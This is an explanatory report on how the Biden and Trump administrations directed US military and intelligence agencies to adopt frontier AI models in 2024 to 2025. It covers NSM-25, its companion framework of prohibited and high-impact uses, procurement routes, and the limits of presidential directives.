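# Federal directives to adopt frontier AI in US national security agencies, 2024 to 2025

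## How presidents direct agencies to use AI

From October 2024 to the end of 2025, the Biden and Trump administrations told the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt the most capable commercial AI models. President Joe Biden gave the first instruction in a national security memorandum, NSM-25, on October 24, 2024. President Donald Trump, who returned to office three months later, dropped much of Biden's AI policy but kept pushing for adoption through executive orders, new rules from the White House budget office and an AI Action Plan in July 2025. He did not replace NSM-25 until June 2026, with another memorandum, NSPM-11. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, the leading AI companies, several of which had barred military uses of their models, also became suppliers to the Pentagon. Whether the directives caused this change depends partly on what a presidential directive can do,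 which is less than its wording tends to suggest.

### The instruments

Five kinds of document matter here. They differ in who issues them and in how easily someone can undo them.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Who must obey | What ends it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president | The officials and agencies it covers | A later presidential order, a court ruling or, in some cases, an act of Congress | Executive Order 14110 (2023) |
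| National security memorandum | The president | The officials and agencies it covers | The same | NSM-25 (2024) |
| OMB memorandum | The White House Office of Management and Budget | Heads of departments and agencies | A later OMB memorandum | M-24-10 (2024) |
| Action plan | White House advisers | Nobody, until an order puts an item into effect | Officials can simply drop it | AI Action Plan (2025) |
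| Department-level memo or directive | A department's secretary | That department | The secretary, a successor or the president | Defense Department Directive 3000.09 |

According to *Executive Orders*, a primer for Congress (Richards, 2021), an executive order has the force of law only if it rests on the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on power that Congress has delegated. Congress can cancel the effect of an order that rests on delegated power. If the Constitution gives the power to the president alone, Congress cannot cancel the order's effect, but it can still refuse to fund it. A later president can usually revoke an order for any reason. For example, in April 1992 George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to post notices that workers need not join a union; Clinton revoked the order, George W. Bush restored the policy, and Obama reversed it again.

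A national security memorandum is much the same as an executive order under another title. According to the Justice Department's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000), a directive's legal effect depends on its substance rather than its title. A directive also stays in force after the president who issued it leaves office, unless it provides otherwise. Each administration chooses its own title for these documents. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019) lists National Security Presidential Directives for George W. Bush, Presidential Policy Directives for Obama and National Security Presidential Memoranda for Trump. Many of these documents stay secret for years, but Biden made NSM-25 public, apart from a classified annex.

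The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) prepares the president's budget and oversees how agencies operate. It numbers its memoranda by fiscal year and can replace them without a presidential signature. M-24-10, the Biden-era rules on agencies' own use of AI, lasted about a year before OMB rescinded it in one sentence of its successor, M-25-21. M-25-21 covers all executive departments and agencies, including independent regulators. It does not bind companies, but the actions agencies take in response may affect contractors, according to Mondaq's *OMB Directs Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption and Devise Governance Strategy*.

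An action plan is weaker still, because it only makes recommendations. Executive Order 14179 of January 2025 required Trump's advisers to write one and submit it to him (Federal Register, 2025), but agencies do not have to follow a recommendation in the plan until someone with authority turns it into an instruction.

A secretary's memo covers only one department, but it may have more effect than higher-level documents because it reaches the people who sign contracts. Presidents know this and sometimes work through a department's own rules. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), for example, Trump gave the secretary 90 days to update the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which is a departmental directive (number 3000.09).

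Outsiders have little means of enforcing these directives. Biden included a standard clause in both Executive Order 14110 and NSM-25 stating that they create no right anyone can enforce against the government. The memorandum therefore gives no one grounds to sue an agency for failing to buy a company's model or for skipping a safeguard.

### Why a directive brings no money

Only Congress can appropriate funds. An executive order cannot draw more from the Treasury than Congress has enacted, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024). Presidents acknowledge this limit in their directives, and both Executive Order 14110 and NSM-25 apply "subject to the availability of appropriations". An agency ordered to adopt frontier AI therefore has to find the money in its existing budget, or request more and wait for Congress to appropriate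 it.

A president can change which projects get priority for existing funds. In the 2023 order, Biden told the board of the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to government computers, to consider prioritizing AI projects for at least a year. Congress can also obstruct an order, and has in the past forbidden agencies to spend any money carrying out a particular section of one. Some orders fail even after a president sets a deadline. In January 2009 Obama directed that the Guantánamo Bay detention facility be closed within a year, but it was still open when the Congressional Research Service described the case in July 2024. A directive is therefore evidence of what a president wanted, but finding out what agencies did requires looking at contracts and spending.

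### National security systems and the two rulebooks

Which AI rules apply to a government tool depends on whether the tool is part of a *national security system*. Congress wrote the definition, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020). It covers any information system, including one that a contractor runs for an agency, whose use involves:

- intelligence activities
- cryptologic work related to national security
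- command and control of military forces
- equipment that is an integral part of a weapon
- functions critical to the direct fulfilment of military or intelligence missions, except routine administration such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel

A system also qualifies, whatever its function, if agencies protect it at all times under procedures for classified information.

In an Army headquarters, a program that ranks possible targets for a commander counts as a national security system because it serves command and control. A chatbot that answers soldiers' questions about their pay on an ordinary office network doesn't, even if it runs on the same commercial model. But the exception for routine administration applies only to the last item in the definition's list, so the chatbot would seem to become a national security system if it ran on a network that is classified throughout.

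One department can therefore fall under two sets of rules. Biden's officials made the split explicit in the 2024 framework, the companion document to NSM-25. The framework's text, in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, places every federal use of AI under either M-24-10 and its successors or the framework itself. OMB's rules cover the pay chatbot, and the framework covers the targeting aid. The framework applies to the AI function, so one AI component does not bring an entire large system under it. NSM-25 has a similar scope. It covers every intelligence agency, but it covers other agencies only when they use AI as a component of a national security system, and it exempts the Executive Office of the President. Cybersecurity for these systems also falls under a separate regime, with the director of the National Security Agency acting as "National Manager," a role that Trump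 set out again in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026).

In its reply to the 2,082 submissions on the draft of M-24-10, OMB (2024) acknowledged that a number of commenters thought the definition too broad and feared that agencies would use it to exempt systems from the rules. OMB kept the exclusion. The commenters had a point, and I could not dismiss their concern without seeing the classified projects, which nobody outside government can see.

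### Executive Order 14110 and its section 4.8

The division into two sets of rules goes back to Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023. In section 10.1, he gave OMB 150 days to write rules for agencies' use of AI (Federal Register, 2023), and OMB issued M-24-10 on March 28, 2024, the last day allowed. But he excluded national security systems from those rules and left them to a separate document.

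Section 4.8 gave the national security adviser and the deputy chief of staff for policy 270 days to run a process across the agencies and submit a proposed national security memorandum to the president. The draft was due by July 26, 2024, about three months before Biden signed the final version, NSM-25. The memorandum had to guide the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and others on the "continued adoption of AI capabilities", with specific testing and risk-management practices for uses that might affect people's rights or safety. It also had to direct action against adversaries' use of AI.

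Biden thus called for both adoption and restraint in a single assignment, a year before NSM-25. The rest of his order also favored adoption, at least for civilian work. He discouraged agencies from imposing broad bans on generative AI, and told the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to work with the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence to make commercial AI easier to buy.

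Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code, and days later told his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under it. Although NSM-25 stemmed from the order, Biden had issued it as a separate directive, so it remained in force until Trump replaced it.

### Frontier models, demand signals and political expectations

NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), defines a *frontier AI model* as a general-purpose system "near the cutting-edge of performance", as measured by widely accepted public benchmarks or similar assessments of reasoning, science and overall capabilities. The definition is relative, with no threshold for size or computing power, and a model can stop qualifying once better ones appear. In late 2024, a handful of companies made models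 that met it. An agency that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying, or at least upgrading, from whichever of them is ahead.

A *demand signal* is a government statement or action that indicates to companies that the government intends to buy something. A funded solicitation is a strong signal. An order to adopt a technology, with no money attached, is weaker, though a company deciding whether to spend a year on security approvals might still act on it. *Political expectation* is a vaguer concept. It is the belief among company leaders that officials or legislators want them to help the military, and that holding back could lose them goodwill on other matters, such as regulation. It can influence companies even when the government isn't offering to buy anything. The two are hard to separate in practice because a single speech can convey both, but they imply different reasons for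 a company's change of course.

### How the Pentagon buys software

Agencies normally buy through contracts under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government-wide rules for soliciting bids, running competitions and setting prices. The alternative is an *other transaction agreement*, a binding contract that is exempt from much of procurement law. Congress first allowed these agreements for defense research in 1989 and later extended them to prototypes and production. The Pentagon can advertise a problem and take short white papers or oral pitches in reply, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) describes. Officials then negotiate terms from scratch, and the company builds a prototype. If the prototype works and the company won the first award competitively, the Pentagon can move to production without another competition.

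The law defines "prototype" broadly. The definition includes a novel application of commercial technology for defense purposes, which covers an existing AI model that a company adapts to military work. A prototype agreement must also meet at least one of four conditions, and the easiest is often the participation of a "nontraditional" defense contractor. Such a contractor need not be small or new: *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, includes Microsoft in the category. The Pentagon's commitments through prototype and production agreements rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024. In March 2025 the secretary of defense made these agreements the default for programs on the department's software acquisition pathway, and in April Trump ordered a general preference for them. The underlying statutes still tie them to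 research or prototyping, among other conditions, and MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026) suggests a possible change in the law for that reason.

This freedom means that auditors see less of what contractors spend and losing bidders have a less certain route to challenge an award. When the parties write their own terms, they also have to negotiate the supplier's restrictions on how the military may use its model.

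Under either route, a contract's headline value may be its *ceiling*, the most it may pay, rather than its *obligation*, the money the government has committed. The Army gave Microsoft a ten-year production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for augmented-reality headsets, then cut the program back. The Pentagon obligated $1.7 billion across all of Microsoft's "other transaction" agreements in fiscal years 2021 through 2024.

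GAO found that companies new to government contracting worry about losing intellectual property rights, about how long an award takes, and about having to build an accounting system that no other customer requires. An other transaction agreement can ease those problems, but a start-up still needs approval to run its software on classified networks and staff with the clearances to support it there. In NSM-25, Biden's officials asked for simpler processes so that companies "without experienced contracting teams" could compete.

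At the end of 2023, several of the main AI companies were not seeking national security work. OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "military and warfare" uses, and Meta's terms for Llama 2 contained a similar ban. Google had pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons but had left itself free to do other military work. Anthropic did not introduce its exceptions for intelligence agencies until 2024.

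## The October 2024 memorandum and its orders to adopt frontier models

Biden signed NSM-25 twelve days before the election that returned Trump to office. The text the White House published runs to nearly 40 pages, according to *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, by the think tank CSIS. Shaw (2025), in *The National Security Memo on AI*, counted more than 80 mandatory tasks, and all of them are for government bodies. On a press call the evening before the release, a reporter asked whether the administration would make AI companies' voluntary safety promises binding. A senior official replied that the emphasis was on "making commitments ourselves as a government" (White House, *Background Press Call*, 2024).

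### The case for moving quickly

Biden began his argument in section 1 by recalling that national security institutions had pioneered radar, the Global Positioning System and nuclear propulsion, whereas the recent advances in AI had happened "mostly outside of Government". Private companies have much of the computing power and engineering skill behind those advances. He expected progress to continue because algorithms and chips kept improving and companies kept investing more.

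An agency that wants this technology therefore has to get it from a supplier that may not need the agency's business. Vivek Chilukuri, one of the researchers who annotated the memorandum for CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024), contrasted the frontier AI companies with the traditional defense industry, in which a few large firms have the government as their ultimate client. The AI companies sell mostly to other private companies. (CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank.)

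Biden wrote that many jobs agencies now do with separate custom-built tools may be better done by systems that rely, at least in part, on "a shared, multi-purpose AI capability". Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the libertarian Mercatus Center, told GZERO Media (2024) that older machine learning systems might identify one kind of object in one kind of satellite image, whereas a frontier model can do such tasks while drawing on broad knowledge of the world.

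Biden warned that if the government failed to act with "responsible speed" it risked losing ground to strategic competitors. He did not name China, though CSIS took most of the document to be about outcompeting it. Paul Scharre of CNAS argued that the American lead is worth little if the best American labs are only 18 to 24 months ahead of their Chinese competitors and the Pentagon is five to ten years behind the private sector in adopting AI. His figures were hypothetical, but the point holds whenever the delay in adoption exceeds the lead.

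The claim about general-purpose models had weaker support. Bill Drexel, also of CNAS, told Just Security, a law and policy forum, that many of the most transformative defense uses of AI to date had little to do with frontier models, and that the memorandum did little for those uses. Sam Bresnick made a similar point in *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of reactions from CSET, a Georgetown University research center. He wrote that frontier models had clear potential in military decision-making and logistics but were largely unproven there, and that the memorandum left out the smaller models that run on drones and other hardware. Biden had qualified the claim with "may", but the memorandum's assignments mostly lack that qualification and concentrate on frontier and general-purpose systems.

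Biden drew three objectives from this argument. The United States must lead the world's development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The government must "harness powerful AI, with appropriate safeguards" for national security. It must also keep working with allies on a stable and responsible framework for governing AI internationally. The orders to adopt frontier models fall under the second objective, and most of them are in section 4.1.

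### What section 4.1 told agencies to do

In section 4.1, Biden ordered officials to remove obstacles to buying and deploying frontier models, starting with procurement. He did not order any agency to buy or deploy one by a given date. On the press call, a senior official went further, saying that the administration was directing agencies to "gain access to the most powerful AI systems and put them to use".

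Within 30 days, the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the spy agencies, had to set up a working group on buying AI for their own use and for national security systems. Within 210 days the group had to send written recommendations to the Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council, the body that oversees the government-wide contracting rules. Biden gave the recommendations five main aims:

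- objective metrics for the safety, security and trustworthiness of AI systems
- faster procurement, within the existing regulation and with checks on safety risks
- simpler processes, so that companies without experienced contracting teams could meaningfully compete
- competitions that attract many bidders, require systems to work together and give priority to a vendor's technical capability
- shared use of AI across agencies, to the greatest degree possible

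A further item let agencies with specific authorities and missions follow other policies where necessary.

The aims on simpler processes and technical capability would have helped the frontier AI companies most, because they had strong models but little history as contractors. But the council only had to "consider proposing amendments" to the regulation, so companies could expect no easier rules before late May 2025, and probably not for a good while after that. In the meantime, the Pentagon could still use other transaction agreements to buy prototypes from newcomers.

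The next obstacle was accreditation, the process in which officials must test software and accept its security risks before it runs on a classified network. Biden told every agency that uses AI on national security systems to take all appropriate steps to speed up "responsible approval" of AI systems and accreditation of the larger systems that contain them. He set no deadline and no target for how long approval should take. Emelia Probasco of CSET thought the process for licensing generative AI services was still too slow, and reported that technology companies had been clamoring for changes to Pentagon policy.

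Legal questions also slowed approval, and analysts may well have to do without a model until their lawyers settle them. Biden therefore told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to review their own rules on issues including models trained on Americans' personal information, the handling of classified material, and barriers to sharing models with allies. The Justice Department had to write guidance on the constitutional questions raised when intelligence agencies acquire and use AI.

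Biden also ordered the Pentagon and ODNI to issue guidance that would allow "consolidated research, development, and procurement" of general-purpose systems, so that several agencies could share one tool while keeping control of sensitive data. Sharing is attractive because frontier models are expensive to run and useful for many jobs. Chilukuri warned that common standards could become tied to particular models and developers, leaving agencies unable to switch when something better appeared. Shared procurement also makes an early sale more important to a company, because one successful contract could lead to work with several agencies.

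The Pentagon and ODNI also had to "seek to engage on an ongoing basis" with AI companies, defense companies and American investors, to learn what new capabilities were coming. The wording is loose enough that officials could comply by holding a few meetings. Including investors makes some sense, because a start-up's backers have a say in whether it spends scarce engineering time on government work, and they may want to hear from the agencies first.

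The memorandum also required agencies to revise their hiring policies and use expedited security clearances where appropriate to bring in AI specialists. In section 6, Biden created an AI National Security Coordination Group of chief AI officers from eleven agencies, co-chaired by those of the Pentagon and ODNI. He suggested that the group work on, among other things, an "agile process" for acquiring, validating and delivering AI faster.

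### The separate role of the AI Safety Institute

In section 3.3, Biden also made the AI Safety Institute the government's primary point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing, before and after a model's release. The institute was a small body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. An official on the press call described the memorandum as the institute's "formal charter".

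The institute was to test whether models could endanger the public or national security, such as by helping with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, or by acting harmfully on their own. Within 180 days it had to pursue tests of at least two frontier models before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation". It would handle unclassified work, while the National Security Agency (NSA) would develop classified tests of cyber risks and the Energy Department would lead on nuclear risks.

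The institute's tests would not show an agency whether to buy the model. In section 3.3(d), Biden stated that the institute's responsibilities do not extend to evaluating AI systems for the government's own national security use. That job stayed with the agencies considering the use, and they remained free to test a model, even before its public release, to decide whether it suited them. If the institute found that a model gives little help to someone designing a pathogen, for example, an intelligence agency would still need to find out whether the model summarizes intercepted messages without inventing details.

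The division protected the agencies' freedom to choose, but it meant companies had to deal with several offices. Colin Shea-Blymyer of CSET warned that the institute might receive complaints from vendors whose products a government purchaser had dropped, and that it would have to explain the limits of its role. He also found that the memorandum gave the institute, which lacked significant funding and staff, full or partial responsibility for eight deliverables within a year. The R Street Institute's *Implications of Biden’s national security memorandum for artificial intelligence* advised readers to watch closely how the Commerce Department handled its larger role in national security.

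### Sullivan's speech

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented the memorandum to military officers and officials at the National Defense University in Washington on the day of its release. He warned that the United States could have better models and still lose to a rival that deployed its own sooner (Sullivan, 2024, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*). He wanted agencies to start using the most advanced systems "just after they're developed", as many private companies do.

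Sullivan acknowledged that the future of AI was very uncertain. Some of the experts he had consulted expected it to keep improving exponentially within the decade, while others thought it had reached a plateau or soon would. He argued that policy had to work in either case. Fast adoption probably does, up to a point. If models keep improving, an agency that is years behind falls further behind each year, and if they stall, the advantage goes to whoever applies the existing ones best. But a long contract for one model, which is sensible if progress stalls, is a bad idea if a better model arrives every few months.

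Taking questions afterward, Sullivan said that adoption had so far happened in a patchwork way, through entrepreneurial people in the various services, according to DefenseScoop's *New White House directive prods DOD, intelligence agencies to move faster*. He said the government now had a framework for telling companies, "Here is a demand signal to industry, we want what you are offering". For example, one part of the military might adopt a tool from a company like IBM and then make it available to the rest.

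Sullivan, the national security adviser, explicitly called NSM-25 a demand signal, but it came without a budget. In his prepared speech, he said he wanted to work with Congress to fund the memorandum's requirements, which Congress had not yet done. Companies could learn from him that the government wanted their models, but not how many it would buy, when, or at what price.

### The calendar and what agencies delivered

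Georgetown Security Studies Review's *The 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI* counted 30 directives with explicit deadlines. Arranged by date, they look like this:

| Days after signing | Date due | Directives | Main items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | November 23, 2024 | 1 | Procurement working group |
| 45 | December 8, 2024 | 1 | AI National Security Coordination Group |
| 90 | January 22, 2025 | 3 | Review of intelligence priorities; AI talent committee; meeting on visa processing |
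| 120 | February 21, 2025 | 4 | Classified cyber testing at the NSA; nuclear testing at the Energy Department |
| 150 | March 23, 2025 | 2 | Minimum cybersecurity guidance for AI; study of joint development with allies |
| 180 | April 22, 2025 | 10 | Tests of two frontier models; guidance for developers; departments' own AI rules; talent and competitiveness studies |
| 210 | May 22, 2025 | 2 | Procurement recommendations; plan for classified biological and chemical evaluations |
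| 240 | June 21, 2025 | 1 | AI tools for biosecurity |
| 270 | July 21, 2025 | 4 | Agencies' reports to the president; reports on model testing |
| 365 | October 24, 2025 | 1 | Joint report on shared AI systems |
| 540 | April 17, 2026 | 1 | Guidance on computational biology research |

Only two of the 30 deadlines fell before Biden's term ended on January 20, 2025, and both required officials to form a group. The 90-day tasks were due two days after he left office. Had Biden signed on July 26, 2024, the day his staff's draft was due, nine more tasks would have come due during his term, but the ten 180-day tasks would still have been due on January 22.

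Biden's Council of Economic Advisers published its study of the AI labor market, the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025), on January 14, more than three months early. The report discusses ways to increase the supply of AI workers, including keeping more foreign graduates in the country and drawing capable people from other fields. It fully completed one of the memorandum's tasks, though it has little to do with military use of AI models.

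The testing work also began quickly. On November 20, 2024, the AI Safety Institute set up a taskforce on Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS, with members from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health, according to the Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024). The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office represented the Pentagon, according to Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* (2024). Biden had not asked for a taskforce by name, but the law firm Hunton's *Agencies Focus on National Security and AI Directives Pursuant to Executive Orders* described it as a way to carry out the memorandum's requirements. The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025,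 according to a note now above the original announcement in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

ODNI came closest to addressing adoption itself. According to Hunton, it issued guidance in late November 2024 on acquiring and using foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build their products. NSM-25 set no date for such guidance, but section 4.1 covers the same subject. Shaw expected the White House to finish the review of intelligence priorities, due on January 22, before the inauguration.

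Beyond these, it is hard to tell what was delivered, partly because the memorandum required little to be made public. Biden required neither the working group nor the Coordination Group to publish anything. Agencies were to send progress reports to the president through the national security adviser, with the first due in July 2025 and others every year after that for at least five years. Ashley Deeks, a law professor who had advised Biden's National Security Council, pointed out in Just Security that Biden required no reports to Congress. The main exception was the departments' own rules on AI, which Biden wanted unclassified and public as far as feasible. An agency could therefore have met or ignored its deadlines without outsiders noticing. The lack of public information about the procurement recommendations after May 22, 2025 does not prove that the working group never sent any.

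GAO later recommended that the Pentagon and three other agencies change their policies so that officials systematically collect lessons from buying AI and other agencies can use them. All four agreed. GAO was not assessing NSM-25, but its recommendation to the Pentagon is some indirect evidence that the sharing Biden had in mind was still incomplete.

### The first assessments

Early readers mostly liked the memorandum's clarity. Castro (2024), in *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, praised Biden for attaching specific action items to each objective and thought Biden took the danger of losing the AI race seriously. CSIS credited the White House with identifying the right problems in hiring, contracting, legal review and cybersecurity, but added that these barriers had long been known and that agencies had struggled to fix them. Chilukuri argued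 that such changes were easy to write in a memorandum but much harder to carry out in agencies that often resist reform. He thought success would take a sustained push from the top over many years.

CSIS noted that, as is usual with directives, any large increase in funding for AI infrastructure had to come from Congress. Sullivan said the administration had received strong bipartisan signals of support from Congress. But he somewhat undercut this optimism in the same speech by complaining that Congress had still not funded the science part of the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act.

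Some of the doubts about timing were practical. In Roll Call's *Biden's AI national security memo calls for heavy lift* (2024), Josh Wallin of CNAS compared carrying out the memorandum to assembling a plane in flight, since agencies would have to hire experts, get them security clearances and start work while the companies' models kept advancing. Michael Horowitz, until recently a Pentagon official responsible for military AI policy, replied that the tasks and deadlines reflected months of discussion among the agencies. John Miller of ITI, a technology trade group, thought the institute could at least begin testing two models within 180 days because it was already working with developers. But he wondered how the tests would fit with the institute's guidance on how to test, which was due the same day.

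The other doubt was whether the next administration would keep the memorandum. The Republican platform promised to repeal Executive Order 14110, which had called for the memorandum, and Castro told Roll Call that a Trump administration would probably "just pull the plug". Chilukuri noted that every deadline after January 20 would depend on the next administration. But Horowitz and others argued that the work would matter whoever won, because both parties wanted the military to adopt AI.

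NSM-25 remained in force for more than sixteen months after the executive order was revoked, until the rescission recorded in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Its survival is weak evidence that agencies kept working on it. As Shaw had pointed out, a president can informally tell agency heads to stop carrying out parts of a memorandum without repealing it. Some of the officials responsible for the work had also left. *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum* (Brainard, 2024) had called American leadership in the most advanced models vital to national security. Brainard's office had to deliver an assessment of the AI industry's competitive position by April 22, 2025, but Biden's appointees left three months before it was due.

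A last group of critics worried that Biden's rules would slow adoption. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute raised this worry about AI in national security. He told Just Security that China would not respect American guardrails, and that the government should keep reviewing its lists of prohibited and high-impact uses to avoid ruling out valuable applications. Dean Ball, who is sometimes counted among these critics, found the memorandum "rather comprehensive", in GZERO Media's paraphrase. His worry was that the administration's broader effort to rein in AI could "slow down adoption of AI by all sorts of businesses".

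Sullivan argued in his speech that the rules would speed adoption, because officials who doubt that a system is safe will be slow to try it. "Uncertainty breeds caution", he said. He compared the rules to early railroad safety standards, which he said had let trains run faster. CSIS gave a more persuasive explanation. Staff in a large bureaucracy fear damaging their careers by breaking a regulation they have never heard of, and a clear list of what is forbidden relieves that fear.

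This is plausible for uses that plainly fall outside the restrictions, such as drafting supply requests, because an officer can check the list and go ahead. It is less plausible for high-impact uses, where the rules add testing, training and monitoring that take time whether or not officials are afraid to proceed. Neither Sullivan nor his critics offered figures on which effect was larger, and none existed yet because the rules were only a few days old. The drafters had at least made mistakes easier to correct by putting the detailed restrictions in a separate framework, which a committee of senior officials could amend without going back to the president.

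## The limits on use in the 2024 framework

The White House's 12-page *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* accompanies NSM-25. In section 4.2 of the memorandum, Biden had asked for the framework's rules to match those of M-24-10, its civilian counterpart, as far as possible. The framework requires each agency to sort its uses of AI on national security systems, and it prohibits some of them. High-impact uses need a set of safeguards, and uses that affect the agency's own staff need a few more. The framework only encourages safeguards for all other uses.

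### Nine prohibited uses

The nine prohibitions share an opening phrase. Agencies may not use AI "with the intent or purpose to" do any of the following:

| Prohibited use | What narrows the ban |
|---|---|
| Profile, target or track people for exercising legal rights such as free expression or assembly | Covers only action based "solely" on that exercise |
| Suppress or burden free speech or the right to a lawyer | Covers only doing so "unlawfully" |
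| Disadvantage someone over ethnicity, national origin, race, sex, gender, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability or religion | Covers only doing so "unlawfully" |
| Detect or infer a person's emotional state from data about them | Agencies may do it for a "lawful and justified reason", such as the health of consenting staff |
| Infer someone's religion, ethnicity, race, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or politics from biometric data | Covers only inferences that rely "solely" on biometrics |
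| Estimate collateral damage and casualties before a strike | Agencies may do it with rigorous testing and trained oversight |
| Make the final decision on someone's immigration status or entry to the country | AI may still inform an official's decision |
| Issue intelligence reports based solely on AI output | Agencies may do it if they warn the reader |
| Remove the human from critical steps in a presidential decision on nuclear weapons | AI may assist if a human stays "in the loop" |

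Because of the opening phrase, an agency does not break the ban on discrimination if its screening tool wrongly flags one ethnic group more often than others and nobody meant it to. The agency would have to catch the problem through the bias checks for high-impact uses. The bans that include the word "unlawfully" cover conduct the law already forbade, so they mostly make clear that using AI does not excuse it.

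The framework lets an agency use AI to estimate how many civilians a strike would kill if it has rigorously tested the system for that purpose and the trained people responsible for such estimates exercise appropriate judgment and care. FedScoop's *AI national security memo aims to avoid U.S. 'squandering' its lead* listed casualty estimates among the newly prohibited uses, but the provision is closer to a conditional permission.

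The nuclear clause has no such exception. Agencies may not use AI to remove a human "in the loop" for "actions critical to informing and ..." that the president makes "to initiate or terminate nuclear weapons employment". The ban therefore covers both informing the president and carrying out the president's orders, whether the decision is to start a nuclear exchange or to end one. But the framework does not define how much the human has to do, so someone given two minutes to approve a machine's assessment of incoming missiles would arguably satisfy the wording.

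No official can waive a prohibition, and department heads can add to the list for their own departments.

A single sentence in the framework leaves autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to Defense Department Directive 3000.09. How the two sets of rules fit together was not obvious even to the Pentagon. DefenseScoop's *How DOD will help agencies comply with the White House's new rules* (2024) reports that John Turner, then acting deputy for policy in the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, confirmed that the department would revisit the directive in light of the new rules. In a later statement he said the directive's approval processes were "well positioned to incorporate" the framework's safeguards.

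### The test for high-impact uses

A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, international norms, democratic values, rights, privacy or safety. Agencies had to check every existing and planned use against this definition. Because officials could easily disagree about what it covers, the drafters added a presumption. AI counts as high-impact if it "controls or significantly influences" the outcome of any of these activities:

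- tracking or identifying people in real time from biometrics alone, for military or law enforcement action
- classifying someone as a terrorist, insider threat or other security threat, to inform decisions that could affect that person's safety, liberty, job, immigration status or rights
- determining someone's immigration status or entry to the country
- anything on M-24-10's own list of sensitive activities, such as facial recognition and social media monitoring, that happens in the United States, affects US persons or bears on immigration
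- designing, testing or managing sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials that could unintentionally become weapons
- deploying malicious software that lets AI rewrite code without human oversight, in ways that risk unintended behavior, uncontrolled spread or damage to critical infrastructure
- producing finished intelligence analysis with AI as the sole means

"Significantly influences" is a lower bar than "principal basis", so an agency cannot avoid the presumption just by having an official sign off on the result. Some high-impact items fall just short of a prohibited use. For example, AI may not make the final decision on an asylum claim, but using it to influence that decision is allowed as a high-impact use.

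The framework does not cover testing a vendor's model solely to decide whether to buy it, or most basic research. A company could therefore demonstrate its model to an agency before anyone had to start implementing the safeguards.

### The minimum practices and who can waive them

Before using high-impact AI, an agency has to write an assessment of its purpose, expected benefits and risks. The assessment should show that the AI suits the task better than the alternatives. If the benefits do not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, the agency should not use the AI. The agency also has to judge the quality of the data behind the system. This is difficult with a commercial frontier model because the provider may not share its training data, so the framework accepts "sufficient descriptive information" from the provider.

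The agency must next test the system in a realistic context, and should not use it if it fails. Someone who did not help develop the system must also evaluate it, though only "to the extent practicable". The agency must look for large differences in performance between demographic groups, train operators in how the particular system fails, and guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. Once the system is running, specific people must remain accountable for decisions based on it. The agency must keep monitoring the system, review it periodically and give staff a way to report misuse.

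Each agency had 60 days to appoint a Chief AI Officer, if it lacked one, and to set up a governance board chaired by that officer or a designee. The officer oversees compliance and maintains an annual inventory of high-impact uses, which goes to the national security adviser. The officer must also remove barriers to the use of AI, which is awkward because the same person may carry out the independent evaluation and is the only one who can grant waivers.

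An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of the minimum practices for a specific application for up to a year, and can renew the waiver. The officer must find in writing that following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The officer must report each waiver to the department head and the national security adviser within three days. Only an annual count of waivers is made public.

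### A worked example

An intelligence agency might want a commercial language model to read travel records, intercepted messages and old case files, and flag people who may be planning an attack. Analysts would review each flag before proposing anyone for a watchlist.

The agency would first check the prohibitions, which bar it from having the model flag people solely for attending protests. If it combined protest attendance with a suspicious flight booking, this prohibition would no longer apply, though other law still might. The use would then be presumed high-impact, even with the analysts' review, because the model would significantly influence whether the agency classifies someone as a suspected terrorist.

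The agency would next have to show that the model does better than its present method, perhaps keyword searches, and obtain the vendor's account of the training data. Then it would have to test the model in a realistic context, which matters a great deal because real attackers are so rare. Suppose the model screens a million people, 100 of whom are dangerous. It catches all 100 but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest, or almost 10,000 people, so about 99 of every 100 people it flags are harmless. On a test set split evenly between dangerous and harmless people, about 99 of every 100 people flagged by the same model would be dangerous, so an agency that ran only that test would badly mislead its analysts about how reliable the flags are.

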